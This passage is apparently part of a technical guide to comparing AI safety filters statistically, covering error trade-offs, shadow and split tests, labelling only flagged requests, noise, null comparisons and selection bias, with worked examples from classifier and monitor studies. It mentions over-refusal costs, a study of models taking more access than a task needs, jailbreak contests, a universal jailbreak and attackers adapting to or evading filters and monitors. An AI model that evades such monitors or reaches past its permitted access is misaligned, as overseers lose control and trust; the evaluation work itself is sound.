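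The margin is a judgement about how many extra interruptions are tolerable, so the team should express it as a number of users. It should do this before seeing the data, because a team that chooses its margin afterwards can make any candidate pass.

### What happened when updates had to meet a looser standard

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) reports both error rates over a long series of filter updates. The paper's system adds probes to an existing safety classifier. The probes read the classifier's internal state, estimate whether its verdict breaks the operator's written policy, and reverse verdicts that are probably wrong. When the traffic changes, a monitor raises an alarm and the operator retrains the probes on newly labelled items.

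They simulated 100 such changes for Llama Guard 3 by adding a category of harm that the probes hadn't trained on. The system accepted an update only if recall was no more than five points below its value before the change and the false-positive rate no more than five points above. It accepted an update in 79 of the 100 cases. Compared with the old probes on the same items, the updated ones did as follows:

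| 79 accepted updates | Better | Unchanged | Worse | Median change (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 44 | 27 | 8 | +1.4 | −4.1 to +9.8 |
| False-positive rate | 12 | 42 | 25 | 0.0 | −1.3 to +0.9 |

Recall improved far more often than it fell, which supports the method. But accepted updates were about twice as likely to raise the false-positive rate as to lower it. The published counts list changes in recall and false positives separately, so they imply only that between 19 and 54 of the 79 updates dominated the old probes on the measured rates.

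Even the measured rates are uncertain, because each decision used only 300 labelled items and the recall figures had standard errors of 3 to 7 points. In the one episode that Sandoval and Topcu describe in detail, about a fifth of the items were harmful. At that share, 300 items would include about 60 harmful ones, so the median gain in recall would mean catching about one more harmful item.

Unlike a non-inferiority test, the rule for accepting an update compares the margin with the measured change and ignores the uncertainty in that measurement. With a standard error of five points, an update whose true recall was ten points too low would still meet the recall limit about one time in six. A good update can also fail. In the detailed episode, the retrained probes failed on the 300 items but met the same standard on a set of 2,820.

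A five-point margin is also much looser for the false-positive rate than for recall. In that episode, the rule allowed recall to fall from 81% to 76%, but it allowed the false-positive rate to more than triple, from 1.9% to 6.9%. In the invented service, an extra five points would interrupt another 500,000 benign requests a day. None of the accepted updates raised the false-positive rate by even one point over the old probes, so the loose limit did little harm in practice.

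In the same episode, Sandoval and Topcu retrained the classifier itself. Its recall rose by 6.3 points, but its false-positive rate rose from 4.7% to 7.5% and exceeded the limit in four of five runs. Adding refitted probes lowered the false-positive rate to 3.3% but lost about half of the gain in recall. That combination dominates the original classifier without probes because it has higher recall (79% against 76%) and a lower false-positive rate.

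### When neither filter dominates

Most candidates catch more harmful items and flag more benign ones, or the reverse. The team then has to put a price on each error. Provost and Fawcett give the standard formula, in which p is the base rate:

Expected cost per request = p × (1 − recall) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-positive rate × cost of a false alarm

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the ranking. The table compares daily costs in the invented service, where 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. The unit is the cost of one false alarm:

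| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Live filter (1%, 82%) | Candidate (1.2%, 85%) | Live filter, lower threshold (3%, 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | **190,000** | 195,000 | 350,000 |
| 1,000 | 280,000 | **270,000** | 400,000 |
| 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 870,000 | **800,000** |

Each option is the cheapest at some price. (A complete comparison would also include the candidate at lower thresholds.) Setting the costs of two filters equal gives the break-even price of a miss:

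Break-even = (1 − p) / p × rise in false-positive rate / rise in recall

The decision is easier to discuss in terms of daily requests. At their current thresholds, the candidate stops 30 more harmful requests a day than the live filter and interrupts about 20,000 more benign ones. That is 9,999 × 0.2 / 3, or about 667, extra false alarms for each additional harmful request stopped.

The break-even value is uncertain. It would be about 4,500 if the true gain in recall were one point and the true rise in false positives were 0.45 points, which are near the unfavourable ends of their 95% intervals. At the favourable ends, the candidate has higher recall and fewer false positives, so no break-even value is needed.

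Harsh and colleagues argue that safety applications should prioritize recall, because missing harmful content is riskier than flagging safe content, and they rank all 14 filters by it. The argument is strongest where one miss could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A wrongly flagged user loses some time or gets a weaker answer, and can often rephrase the question.

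Ranking by recall alone, however, puts no limit on false positives. Qwen Guard, which ranked first, flagged 46% of the benign items. Its recall was about 7 points higher than second-placed Nemotron's, but its false-positive rate was about 15 points higher. On the benchmark, where most items are harmful, this trade-off is worthwhile if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. If only 1 in 10,000 items were harmful, a miss would have to be more than about 22,000 times as bad, assuming the same error rates. That figure is probably too high for ordinary traffic, because around four-fifths of the benign items had toxicity scores between 0.3 and 0.5, just below the cut-off for a harmful label.

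One argument for weighting false positives heavily is that they far outnumber harmful requests in the invented service. Another is that the model may still refuse a harmful request the filter misses, but nothing later in the process restores a benign request the filter blocks. People who tire of interruptions can also move to a service with weaker safeguards, where the filter can't block any harmful requests they make. Axios's quote from the founder whose users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions, supports these arguments. Anthropic also gave them some weight when it retrained the biology filter two months after launch to reduce fallbacks.

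Much of the disagreement is really about which service and which harm people have in mind. The base rate matters just as much.

*The Safety Operator* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that show how the share of harmful requests affects the trade-off between stopping attacks and refusing harmless requests, though it tested a written safety instruction to a small Google model and not a filter. The instruction lowered the attack success rate from 26.5% to 13.8% but raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 11.6% to 19.6%. If harmful and harmless requests were equally common, the instruction would be worth having as long as a successful attack was more than about 0.63 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If only 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, an attack would have to be about 6,300 times as bad. The real threshold is probably lower, because the harmless requests in the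 test were counterparts of the harmful ones and so were harder than everyday questions.

A team seldom needs to agree on exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Provost and Fawcett suggest checking whether the best choice changes within the range of costs that people consider plausible. In one of their examples, a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a miss $200 to $250, and the same classifier is best throughout. With a wider range, any of three classifiers could be best. If everyone on the team thinks a miss is between 1,000 and 3,000 times as bad as a false alarm, they can disagree about the figure and still choose the invented candidate over both settings of the live filter.

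## What live traffic can and cannot confirm

All the comparisons so far use stored items, and a filter can behave differently on the requests people send. One reason is that its false-positive rate depends heavily on the subject. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 paper on Anthropic's first system, reports that a filter against chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary Claude conversations and 3.4 points on conversations about chemistry. The filter also flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test.

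Two filters with the same false-positive rate on a test set may have different rates in production. Cunningham and colleagues set both their older pair of filters and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the older pair refused 0.073% of requests and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%, about half as many. These rates come from the first week after each system's deployment, so a change in traffic may explain part of the gap.

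Some false alarms are also too odd to predict. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a user who asked "What is protein?" in the week Fable 5 launched was moved to a weaker model. A set of benign look-alikes probably wouldn't include that question, because it doesn't look harmful.

Live traffic is much less informative about recall. In the invented service, only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and no requests are labeled.

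### Replays, shadow runs and split tests

In a replay, the team runs both filters on logged requests. As in a benchmark, every request gets a verdict from each filter, and the team can repeat the test for as long as it keeps the logs. But if the live filter cut an answer short, the log contains only the part before the cut. A candidate filter that would have flagged a later sentence doesn't receive it, so the team may wrongly record a miss.

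In a shadow run, the candidate filter scores live traffic as it arrives, but only the live filter's verdicts take effect. The run also measures how fast the candidate is and how much computing power it uses. Cunningham and colleagues ran their production system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and found that it needed about one-eighth of the computing power of their earlier two-stage design.

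A shadow run can't test the blocking itself. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its first system, a programming error let them receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the output filter had flagged an answer. A shadow run would have recorded a correct flag without revealing the error.

Replays and shadow runs also share a bias, because the live filter has influenced the traffic. Suppose an attacker tries five wordings of a request, and the live filter flags the first four and passes the fifth. The attacker stops there, so the log ends with an attempt that the live filter missed. A candidate that is no better overall may well flag that wording, since the attacker adapted it to a different filter. Against the candidate, the same attacker might have succeeded on the third attempt.

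In a randomised split, the team assigns each user at random to one of the filters, and that filter's verdicts take effect for that user. Only this design shows how people respond to the candidate filter.

| Design | What it measures well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Flag rates and disagreements on past requests | New traffic, and the rest of any answer the live filter cut short |
| Shadow run | Flag rates, disagreements, speed and cost on current requests | Faults in the blocking, and users' reactions |
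| Randomised split | Users' behaviour under each filter | Both filters' verdicts on the same requests |

### How blocked users distort a split test

Random assignment makes the two groups of users similar at the start, but their requests soon differ because people react to being blocked. In an invented test, each group has 100 attackers, who keep trying until one attempt gets through or they have made ten. The live filter flags each attempt with a probability of 80% and the candidate with a probability of 90%:

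| Invented test | Live filter | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests sent | 446 | 651 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 357 | 586 |
| Attackers who get through | 89 | 65 |

The candidate flags 64% more harmful requests, but much of that increase comes from attackers having to try more often. Its recall is only ten points higher. The number of attackers who get through falls by about a quarter, which is probably the most important figure for safety. A team couldn't work out either result from the number of flags alone.

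Benign users distort the results too. Some rephrase a blocked question and set off the filter again, which raises the count of false alarms, while others give up. Suppose biologists make up 1% of users and receive half the false alarms. If most of them leave in the first week, the false-positive rate drops by nearly half in the second week, even though the filter is no more accurate.

Attackers can also undermine the split by opening several accounts and using whichever has the weaker filter. Their successes then count against that filter alone, even though the stronger filter might have failed after a few more attempts.

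As precautions, the team can compare users instead of requests and keep users in the analysis even if they leave. It can also run the other filter in the background for each group, which gives two verdicts on every request. It should not assign individual requests at random, because a blocked user could then resend the same text until it reached the more lenient filter.

### Labelling only what a filter flags

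A replay or shadow run gives the two verdicts needed for the paired table, but someone still has to decide which requests were harmful. Nobody can read 10 million requests a day, and a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one harmful request. The practical solution is to label only the requests that at least one filter flagged.

Schatzkin and colleagues described this design in 1987 for medical screening. Doctors comparing two tests face a similar problem because they can rarely justify an invasive follow-up for people who test negative on both.

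Suppose the labels show that both filters caught 780 harmful requests, only the candidate caught 70, and only the live filter caught 40. With H for the unknown total number of harmful requests:

Candidate's recall = (780 + 70) / H

Live filter's recall = (780 + 40) / H

Ratio of recalls = 850 / 820 = 1.04

The unknown total cancels, so the team learns that the candidate catches about 4% more harmful requests than the live filter. It doesn't learn either filter's recall, because H includes the requests that both filters missed. The same counts are consistent with very different situations:

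| Harmful requests missed by both (invented) | Live filter's recall | Candidate's recall | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 95.5% | 3.4 |
| 110 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 3.0 |
| 890 | 46.1% | 47.8% | 1.7 |
| 8,010 | 9.2% | 9.6% | 0.3 |

The first row gives the highest recall each filter could have. There is no corresponding minimum, so a ratio of 1.04 could describe two excellent filters or two very poor ones.

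The ratio has its own confidence interval. The standard error of its natural logarithm is:

Standard error = √[(70 + 40) / (850 × 820)] = 0.0126

This gives a 95% interval from about 1.01 to 1.06. McNemar's test uses only the 70 and the 40, so its p-value is still 0.004. If a few persistent attackers sent many of these requests, the team should treat each attacker's requests as one cluster.

Estimating the missing number from the overlap between the filters makes recall look higher than it is, because filters tend to miss the same things. The candidate caught 780 of the 820 harmful requests that the live filter caught, or 95%. If the two filters' misses were unrelated, the candidate would also catch about 95% of all harmful requests, and only about four would escape both filters. In the benchmark version of this example, 110 escaped both.

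False positives are much easier to measure. Almost every request is benign, so the team can get each filter's false-positive rate almost exactly by dividing the number of benign requests it flags by the total number of requests.

The labelling is still a lot of work. At the rates in the earlier benign test, the two filters would together flag about 150,000 benign requests a day and 890 harmful ones. A team that labelled one in ten of these would read about 15,000 requests and expect to find seven harmful ones caught only by the candidate and four caught only by the live filter. Those counts are far too small to show which filter has the higher recall, so a useful comparison could take weeks. Only about 1 in 90,000 of the requests that neither filter flagged would be harmful, so estimating H by sampling them is impractical.

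### Did refusals really fall by 87%?

Anthropic judged its two generations of Constitutional Classifiers partly on live traffic, but the best-known result for the first version, a fall in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, came from a benchmark. According to its announcement, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the filters. Both rates describe the whole system, and the model refused 14% of the prompts on its own.

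Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week. In more than 300,000 chats, 339 people tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful questions in a field.

The attackers had some advantages, since an automatic grader showed them when an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic didn't update the filters during the week. But the contest still showed how long the filters would withstand people who kept adapting, which the 4.4% figure doesn't measure.

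The claim about live traffic is the 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The two papers show that these figures measure different things:

| | First version: 0.38% | Second version: 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| **Quantity** | Increase in refusals over the unguarded model | Share of all requests that the filter flagged |
| **Guarded model** | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| **Harms covered** | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
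| **Traffic** | 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations | One month of production traffic |

The units may also differ. The first paper counts conversations and the second counts queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. If each conversation contained five, a rate of 0.05% per query could mean up to 0.25% per conversation.

The first figure is also imprecise. An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is only 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic reports that it wasn't statistically significant. That may understate the evidence, because the published error bars appear to treat the guarded and unguarded systems as separate samples. If both systems used the same stored answers, the filters could only add refusals. All 19 differences between the systems would then be added refusals, which is clearly significant, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.6 points. If the model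 wrote new answers for each system, some of the 19 could be chance variation in its own refusals.

Not all the differences favor the second version, since it covers more kinds of weapon and so might be expected to flag more requests. When the first paper's team applied its improved method to a similarly broad policy, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. The 0.05% figure is 97% lower than that, but only about a third lower than the rate for the later paper's own version of the older filters.

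Different thresholds probably explain much of this range. The first paper's thresholds could raise the refusal rate on WildChat's longer conversations by as much as 0.5 percentage points and refuse up to 5% of its single questions. The later paper's limit on WildChat was only 0.1%. Much of the 87% could therefore have come from a stricter limit on refusals, which the first version could also have used with some loss of recall.

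The 87% figure also leaves out a small rise in refusals. Between the older filters and the final system, Cunningham and colleagues built the exchange classifier and a two-stage design, which refused 0.038% and 0.036% of production traffic. The final system refused more than either. Its clearest advantage was that it used less compute. It may also be harder to attack, since red-teamers found only one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. But at the two-stage design's rate, they would have expected to find about two, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

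The evidence does support the more modest claim that the new system flagged only about 1 in 2,000 requests to Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, a low rate for a filter covering four kinds of weapon. To measure the improvement, Anthropic would need to run the first version in shadow on the same traffic and label the requests on which the two versions disagreed. This would also reveal any harmful requests that the first version caught and the new one missed.

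### When another classifier supplies the labels

Reading requests is slow, so a team may use a stronger classifier to label the harmful ones. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses one to evaluate Anthropic's self-assessment monitor. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction to the conversation, and Claude replies with a verdict, the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a sentence of explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. The monitor doesn't block anything, according to Business Today, so Anthropic can run it on a large share of traffic without interrupting users.

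The 78% reported for the monitor on Fable 5 is its agreement with that stronger classifier, a language model given written instructions. This agreement can be well above or below the monitor's true recall.

Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful. The stronger classifier, which serves as the reference, flags 800 of them and also flags 200 benign conversations by mistake. Two invented monitors could each flag 780 of those 1,000 conversations:

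| Conversations flagged by each invented monitor | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and flagged by the reference (800) | 640 | 760 |
| Benign, but flagged by the reference (200) | 140 | 20 |
| Harmful, but missed by the reference (200) | 10 | 160 |
| **Agreement with the reference** | **78%** | **78%** |
| **True recall** | **65%** | **92%** |

Monitor 1's mistakes count as correct when they match the reference's mistakes. Monitor 2 flags 160 harmful conversations that the reference missed, and these count as false positives. In an A/B test that relied on this reference, the monitors would look equally good, although Monitor 2 catches 270 more harmful conversations.

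The reference's false alarms matter more when harm is rare. In this example, it wrongly flags only 0.02% of benign conversations. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, about 1,000 of its 1,800 flags would be wrong, and the agreement figure would depend mostly on how often the monitor made the same mistakes.

Anthropic's monitor could err in either direction. The monitor and the reference are both language models, so the same disguise may fool both. Someone who has persuaded Claude that a request is innocent may also have influenced its assessment of the conversation, and Anthropic acknowledges that the monitor can miss people who deliberately try to evade it. But Zhang and colleagues report that since June the monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. If the reference would have missed that misuse too, the 78% figure doesn't reflect the monitor's success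 in finding it.

The 94% agreement on high-priority conversations is encouraging because it suggests that many of the disagreements involve milder or more doubtful cases. But this figure too leaves out anything the reference missed.

People can correct some of these errors by reading random samples of the conversations that both classifiers flagged and of those that only one flagged. Reading only the disagreements would miss the mistakes the classifiers share, such as the 140 benign conversations that Monitor 1 and the reference both flagged. The hardest errors to find are the 190 harmful conversations that both missed, because they are mixed in with almost a million benign ones. Anthropic could plant known attacks in the traffic to see how many the monitor catches, but that would again measure recall on a benchmark.

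## How gains appear without an improvement

A candidate filter can beat the live filter in a test without being any better. This can happen if the team moved the threshold or let the filter read text that the attacker never sent. Noise and selection are harder to spot because they remain after the team has matched the false-positive rates and checked the inputs. Noise means that the same filter gives different verdicts on repeated runs. Selection means that a team tries many candidates and reports the one with the highest score, whose lead is usually partly luck.

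### Why a filter can change its verdict

With the same weights, software and hardware, a small classifier should give an item the same score every time, but a filter that is a language model often doesn't. Sampling causes this variation, because the software draws each word at random using probabilities the model calculates. If the model reasons before it gives a verdict, one different word early on can lead to different reasoning and a different verdict. The team can remove this source of noise by making the software always take the most probable word.

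*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* measured how much results vary on repetition by putting the same 180 questions about self-interest twice to each of 40 versions of two small open models. The questions tested whether the model would take more access or resources than its task needed. For a typical version, the share of acceptable answers differed by about three percentage points between the two rounds. The study also cites earlier work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which repeated answers from unchanged versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

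Rounding is another source of noise. A computer that keeps four significant digits gets 1,000 when it adds 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,001. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers may depend on the processor's model and on how many items it handles at once. A score of 0.8000 in one batch could therefore be 0.7999 in another, which changes the verdict if the threshold is 0.80.

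In a single-score classifier, this affects only the few items almost exactly on the threshold, but in a system that takes many steps, small differences can build up. *TRACE* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot that follows a person through a building, running one unchanged controller three times on the same 1,380 episodes. Between any two runs, only 75% to 78% of the episodes ended the same way, which the paper attributes to non-deterministic GPU calculations.

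A filter that runs on another company's servers can also change without notice, because providers sometimes update a model and keep its name. The drift study describes a test of ChatGPT-5 by Kirgis and colleagues, who used the same model name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Moving an unchanged model to another server may also affect the results. In the drift study, measurements of one model varied by up to about three points between servers, though these differences were no longer significant once replies that took no clear position were excluded.

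An automated judge, usually a language model that decides whether an answer is harmful, adds noise. When the drift study's judge scored 600 stored replies a second time, it changed about nine labels (1.5%). The judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the study's comparisons, and most of the rest came from the models under test, so asking more questions would have improved precision more than finding a better judge. With a weaker judge or a policy with less clear boundaries, the opposite could be true. A team comparing two filters can avoid most judge noise by labelling each item once and using the stored label for both.

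### Running a filter against itself

In a null comparison, the team runs the live filter twice and analyses the second run as though it came from a candidate. The true gain is zero, so any apparent gain comes from noise or a mistake in the test code. If the filter is supposed to be deterministic, the measured gain should be exactly zero, and the team should explain any other result before it tests a candidate.

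Suppose the invented live filter reasons before each verdict, and two runs on the 1,000 harmful items disagree on 30 of them. The standard error of the apparent gain is √30 / 1,000, or about 0.55 percentage points, so about one null comparison in 20 should show a gain or loss of more than 1.1 points. The usual analysis already allows for this noise, because random verdict changes add discordant items to the paired table, which raises the standard error.

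The usual analysis doesn't allow for noise that moves many items in the same direction, such as a software update between the two runs. To find it, the team has to repeat the null comparison at different times and on different servers. Suppose ten of them give apparent gains with a standard deviation of 1.2 points instead of the expected 0.55. The shared noise is then √(1.2² − 0.55²), or about 1.07 points, and the team should add it to the 1.04 points from the candidate's paired table:

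Total standard error = √(1.04² + 1.07²) = 1.49 points

The smallest gain worth reporting is about twice the standard error, so this threshold rises from 2.0 points to 2.9. The candidate's three-point gain barely exceeds it, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 5.9 points. The 2.9-point threshold is approximate, because ten null comparisons measure the spread only to within about 25%.

The drift study asked every question twice, which produced 40 null comparisons on each of three sets of questions. Its 95% intervals excluded zero in three of the 120 comparisons, fewer than the six or so expected by chance. The intervals were therefore wide enough to cover the noise within a session, but they didn't account for differences between servers.

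### A safety gain that disappeared

Null comparisons changed one of Lyu and colleagues' conclusions. They had built a safety gate that slows their robot when a small classifier's estimate of collision risk reaches a threshold. One version located people with an ordinary image detector instead of taking their exact positions from the simulator. Across five separately trained controllers, this version reduced the share of episodes that ended in a collision by 1.09 percentage points (p = 0.004).

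Two other results made the researchers doubt the apparent improvement. Repeated tests of one unchanged controller had differed by 0.58, 0.65 and 1.23 points. A wrongly configured gate also appeared to cut collisions by 1.07 points, although it acted on only 0.18% of the robot's steps. That apparent benefit came from episodes in which the gate never acted. In each comparison, the researchers had tested the gated robot after the ungated one, so any change in testing conditions between the two would look like an effect of the gate.

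They ran the comparison again with both robots tested at the same time on the same machines, and added two null pairs in which neither robot had a gate:

| Comparison | Change in collision rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gate with image detector, tested after the ungated robot | −1.09 | −1.80 to −0.36 |
| Gate with image detector, tested at the same time | −0.22 | −0.96 to 0.52 |
| No gate on either side (two pairs, averaged) | −0.29 | −1.52 to 0.98 |
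| Gate with the simulator's knowledge, tested at the same time | −3.77 | −4.67 to −2.90 |

The gate with the image detector now did no better than no gate. The two null pairs, each made up of identical robots, showed differences of −1.38 and +0.80 points, so a difference of about one point could occur without any improvement. The original gate's reduction of 3.77 points was much larger and appeared with all five controllers. On a task with vaguer instructions, another gate's reduction shrank from 0.59 points (p = 0.043) to 0.06 (p = 0.90) when both robots ran at the same time.

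Lyu and colleagues conclude that the order of testing explains the first result for the image detector. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. The two estimates differ by 0.87 points, which could itself be chance, and the second is still consistent with a real reduction of almost one point. Two null pairs are also too few to measure a spread. Each involved a single controller, whereas the real comparison averaged five, which should make it less noisy. A null comparison is most informative when it has the same size and timing as the real one.

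A team comparing filters can copy the better design by sending each item to the live filter, the candidate and a second copy of the live filter within a few moments, on the same servers and in random order. The extra copy adds about half to the cost of the test and provides a null comparison under the same conditions.

### Could the test have found a difference?

A test that never detects anything would pass every null comparison, so a test also needs a positive control, a comparison where a difference is known to exist. The drift study created one by training copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, with all correct answers for one copy and all subtly harmful answers for another. The copy trained on harmful advice gave 12 points fewer acceptable answers to the self-interest questions (95% interval 8 to 17), so the test could detect a change of that size. For a filter,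 the team could retrain the live version without the examples of one attack technique and check that the test shows lower recall.

When a test finds no difference, the team should state how large a difference it could have missed. The drift study does this with an equivalence bound, the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. If a candidate's gain is 0.5 points with a standard error of 1.04, the 90% interval runs from −1.2 to 2.2 points, so the bound is ±2.2 points. The team can then compare the bound with the non-inferiority margin it set before the test. The drift study used ±5 points as its main reference value but hadn't fixed it before measuring, so readers should judge the bounds for themselves.

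An equivalence bound applies only to the settings tested. One copy of Qwen, trained on a 75% harmful mixture, stayed within 3 points of the copy trained on correct advice when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, its rate of acceptable answers was 30 points lower. A team testing a reasoning filter should use the reasoning setting the filter will run with in service, since operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money.

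The study's refusal test used 35 harmful requests, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than 11 to 23 points. A team using such a set might find no change after a filter had lost a tenth of its recall.

### The best of many candidates

Noise does more damage when a team tries many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose it tests 20 candidates, none of which is any better than the live filter. Each measured gain has a standard error of 1.04 points, and the errors are independent. Some candidates will score too high and others too low, and the team will pick one that scored too high. The highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean:

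Average apparent gain of the best candidate = 1.87 × 1.04 = 1.9 points

The chance that at least one of the 20 passes a one-sided test at the 2.5% level is:

1 − 0.975²⁰ = 40%

The problem grows with the number of candidates, though the apparent gain grows slowly:

| Candidates, none better than the live filter | Average apparent gain of the best (points) | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
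| 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 40% |
| 48 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 100 | 2.6 | 92% |

Statisticians call this overstatement selection bias or the winner's curse. The candidates' errors are usually correlated, because the team compares every candidate with the same live filter on the same items, and this correlation reduces the overstatement. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of the 20 would show an average gain of 1.4 points instead of 1.9. Errors are even more correlated among candidates that differ only slightly in their thresholds, so 100 of them may create less bias than five unrelated designs.

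Choosing the highest-scoring candidate is still sensible if some candidates really are better. If the true gains vary around zero with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring of 20 candidates would have an average apparent gain of 2.7 points and an average true gain of 1.3. The team would typically find a better filter but report about twice its true improvement.

A correction for multiple comparisons solves part of this problem. The simplest version multiplies the p-value by the number of candidates. The invented candidate that gained three points had a p-value of 0.004, which would become 0.08 if it were the best of 20. The count has to include candidates that the team dropped. In his ranking of nine models, Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairs, though he highlighted only the eight gaps between neighbours. But a correction changes only the p-value, so the measured gain is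 still too high, and the team needs new items to measure the real gain.

The drift study handled this well. A preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour, and the study pursued the two with the clearest shifts, one of them self-interest. Because this choice would favour lucky results, the study used new questions for both. The shift in self-interest fell from about 18 points in the preliminary run to 12 on the new questions. Such a fall is expected after selection, but the first estimate was very imprecise, with an interval from about 7 to 30 points, so ordinary noise could also explain it.

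### How often an accepted update is no better

*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often teams would be misled if they accepted every update that scored higher. This single-author preprint tested classifiers of tabular data, such as health records, but no safety filters. In most experiments, the software chose from 173 possible changes, each a new threshold or a mixture of the current model with other classifiers. A "naive" rule picked the change with the best score on the validation data and accepted it if it beat the current model on those same data.

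To find out which accepted updates were real improvements, Sunaryono set aside a locked reference dataset at the start and did not use it to choose or accept updates. An accepted update counted as a false improvement if it did no better than the current model on this data.

Sunaryono then tested a stricter rule, the BRIDGE gate:

1. Divide the validation data into three parts.
2. Choose the best change using two parts and test it on the third. Do this three times, so that each part serves once as the test.
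3. Combine the three sets of test results, resample them 20,000 times, and find the gain that 95% of the resamples exceed.
4. Accept an update only if that gain is more than 0.5 points. If so, choose the change again using all three parts, and deploy it.

The gate greatly reduced the share of accepted updates that were false improvements:

| Data | Naive rule | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 19.1% | 1.1% |
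| 1,400 synthetic tasks | 20.7% | 1.7% |
| 12 clinical tasks | 20.0% | 0% |
| 39 supporting datasets | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 14 datasets from the OpenML collection | 25.6% | 1.0% |

Most of the false improvements were small. Between 38% and 64% of apparent gains of half a point or less were false, depending on the collection. The share was between 0% and 4% for apparent gains above two points, and none of the 726 apparent gains above five points was false.

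Most of the benefit came from requiring the gain to be clearly larger than the noise. When Sunaryono kept the resampling and the 0.5-point margin but used the same data to choose and judge the update, still only 0% to 3.4% of accepted updates were false improvements. Selection probably had little effect here because many of the 173 options were near copies of one another. The naive rule overstated the gain by only 0.34 points on average. Selection had a larger effect with 11,249 options. On the two-class OpenML datasets, 9.2% of accepted updates were false improvements when the same data was used for both choosing and judging, compared with 3.4% under the full gate.

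McNemar's test protected poorly against false improvements when Sunaryono applied it to the same data used to choose the update. On the synthetic tasks, 135 updates passed the test and 47 of them were false improvements, a higher share than under the naive rule. One reason is that the test is valid only if nobody used the data to choose between candidates. Another is that it measures accuracy, whereas the software chose updates by F1.

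The gate's main drawback is that it rejects many real improvements. Per 100 decisions on the 11 new datasets, the naive rule accepted 59.5 updates that gained more than half a point on the reference, and BRIDGE accepted 24.9. Across the collections, BRIDGE kept between 34% and 80% of such updates. A simpler method, which chooses on two-thirds of the data and tests on the rest, had about as few false improvements as BRIDGE but accepted only 13.4 of these larger gains per 100 decisions on the new datasets. Each rejected improvement to a safety filter leaves users with a weaker filter for longer, so a team should treat an update's narrow failure at the gate as a reason to collect more items.

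The method should transfer to filters, since it needs only labels and the two sets of verdicts. The rates probably won't transfer, because they depend on how many of the proposed changes are real improvements. In Sunaryono's tests, improvements were fairly easy to find because the current model used an untuned threshold. A mature filter has fewer improvements left to find, so a larger share of its apparent gains would be false.

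The team would also have to set a much tighter margin for the false-positive rate, although 0.5 points might suit recall. The resampling treats every row as independent, so the team would have to resample whole families of attacks instead and keep each family within one part of the data.

A gate that uses a single score can also accept a moved threshold as an improvement. In the main score for the clinical tasks, one correct flag offset four false alarms. For every 1,000 patients, the accepted updates flagged 91 more who had the condition and 197 more who didn't, raising the total flagged from 98 to 386. Much of the gain may have come from flagging more people, although it was a real improvement by the chosen score and none of these updates failed on the reference. For a filter, the team should apply the gate to recall at a matched false-positive rate.

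### Test items in the training data

A locked set doesn't help if the candidate was trained on it. Leakage of this kind is common across machine learning. Sunaryono cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found some form of leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields.

In an A/B test of filters, leakage tends to favour the candidate because it is newer. Public benchmarks get copied into other datasets over time, so a filter trained this year is more likely to have been trained on them than one from last year. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 harmful items are in the candidate's training data. The live filter catches 41 of them, in line with its usual 82% recall, while the candidate catches all 50 because it has memorised them. Its recall on the full set comes out 0.9 points higher, even though it is no better on the other items.

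Leakage can also happen by hand. A developer reads the test items that the live filter missed, writes similar training examples, and retrains. The candidate may then catch those items and very little else. Reading the misses is still a good way to improve a filter, but those items then become development data, and the team needs others for the test.

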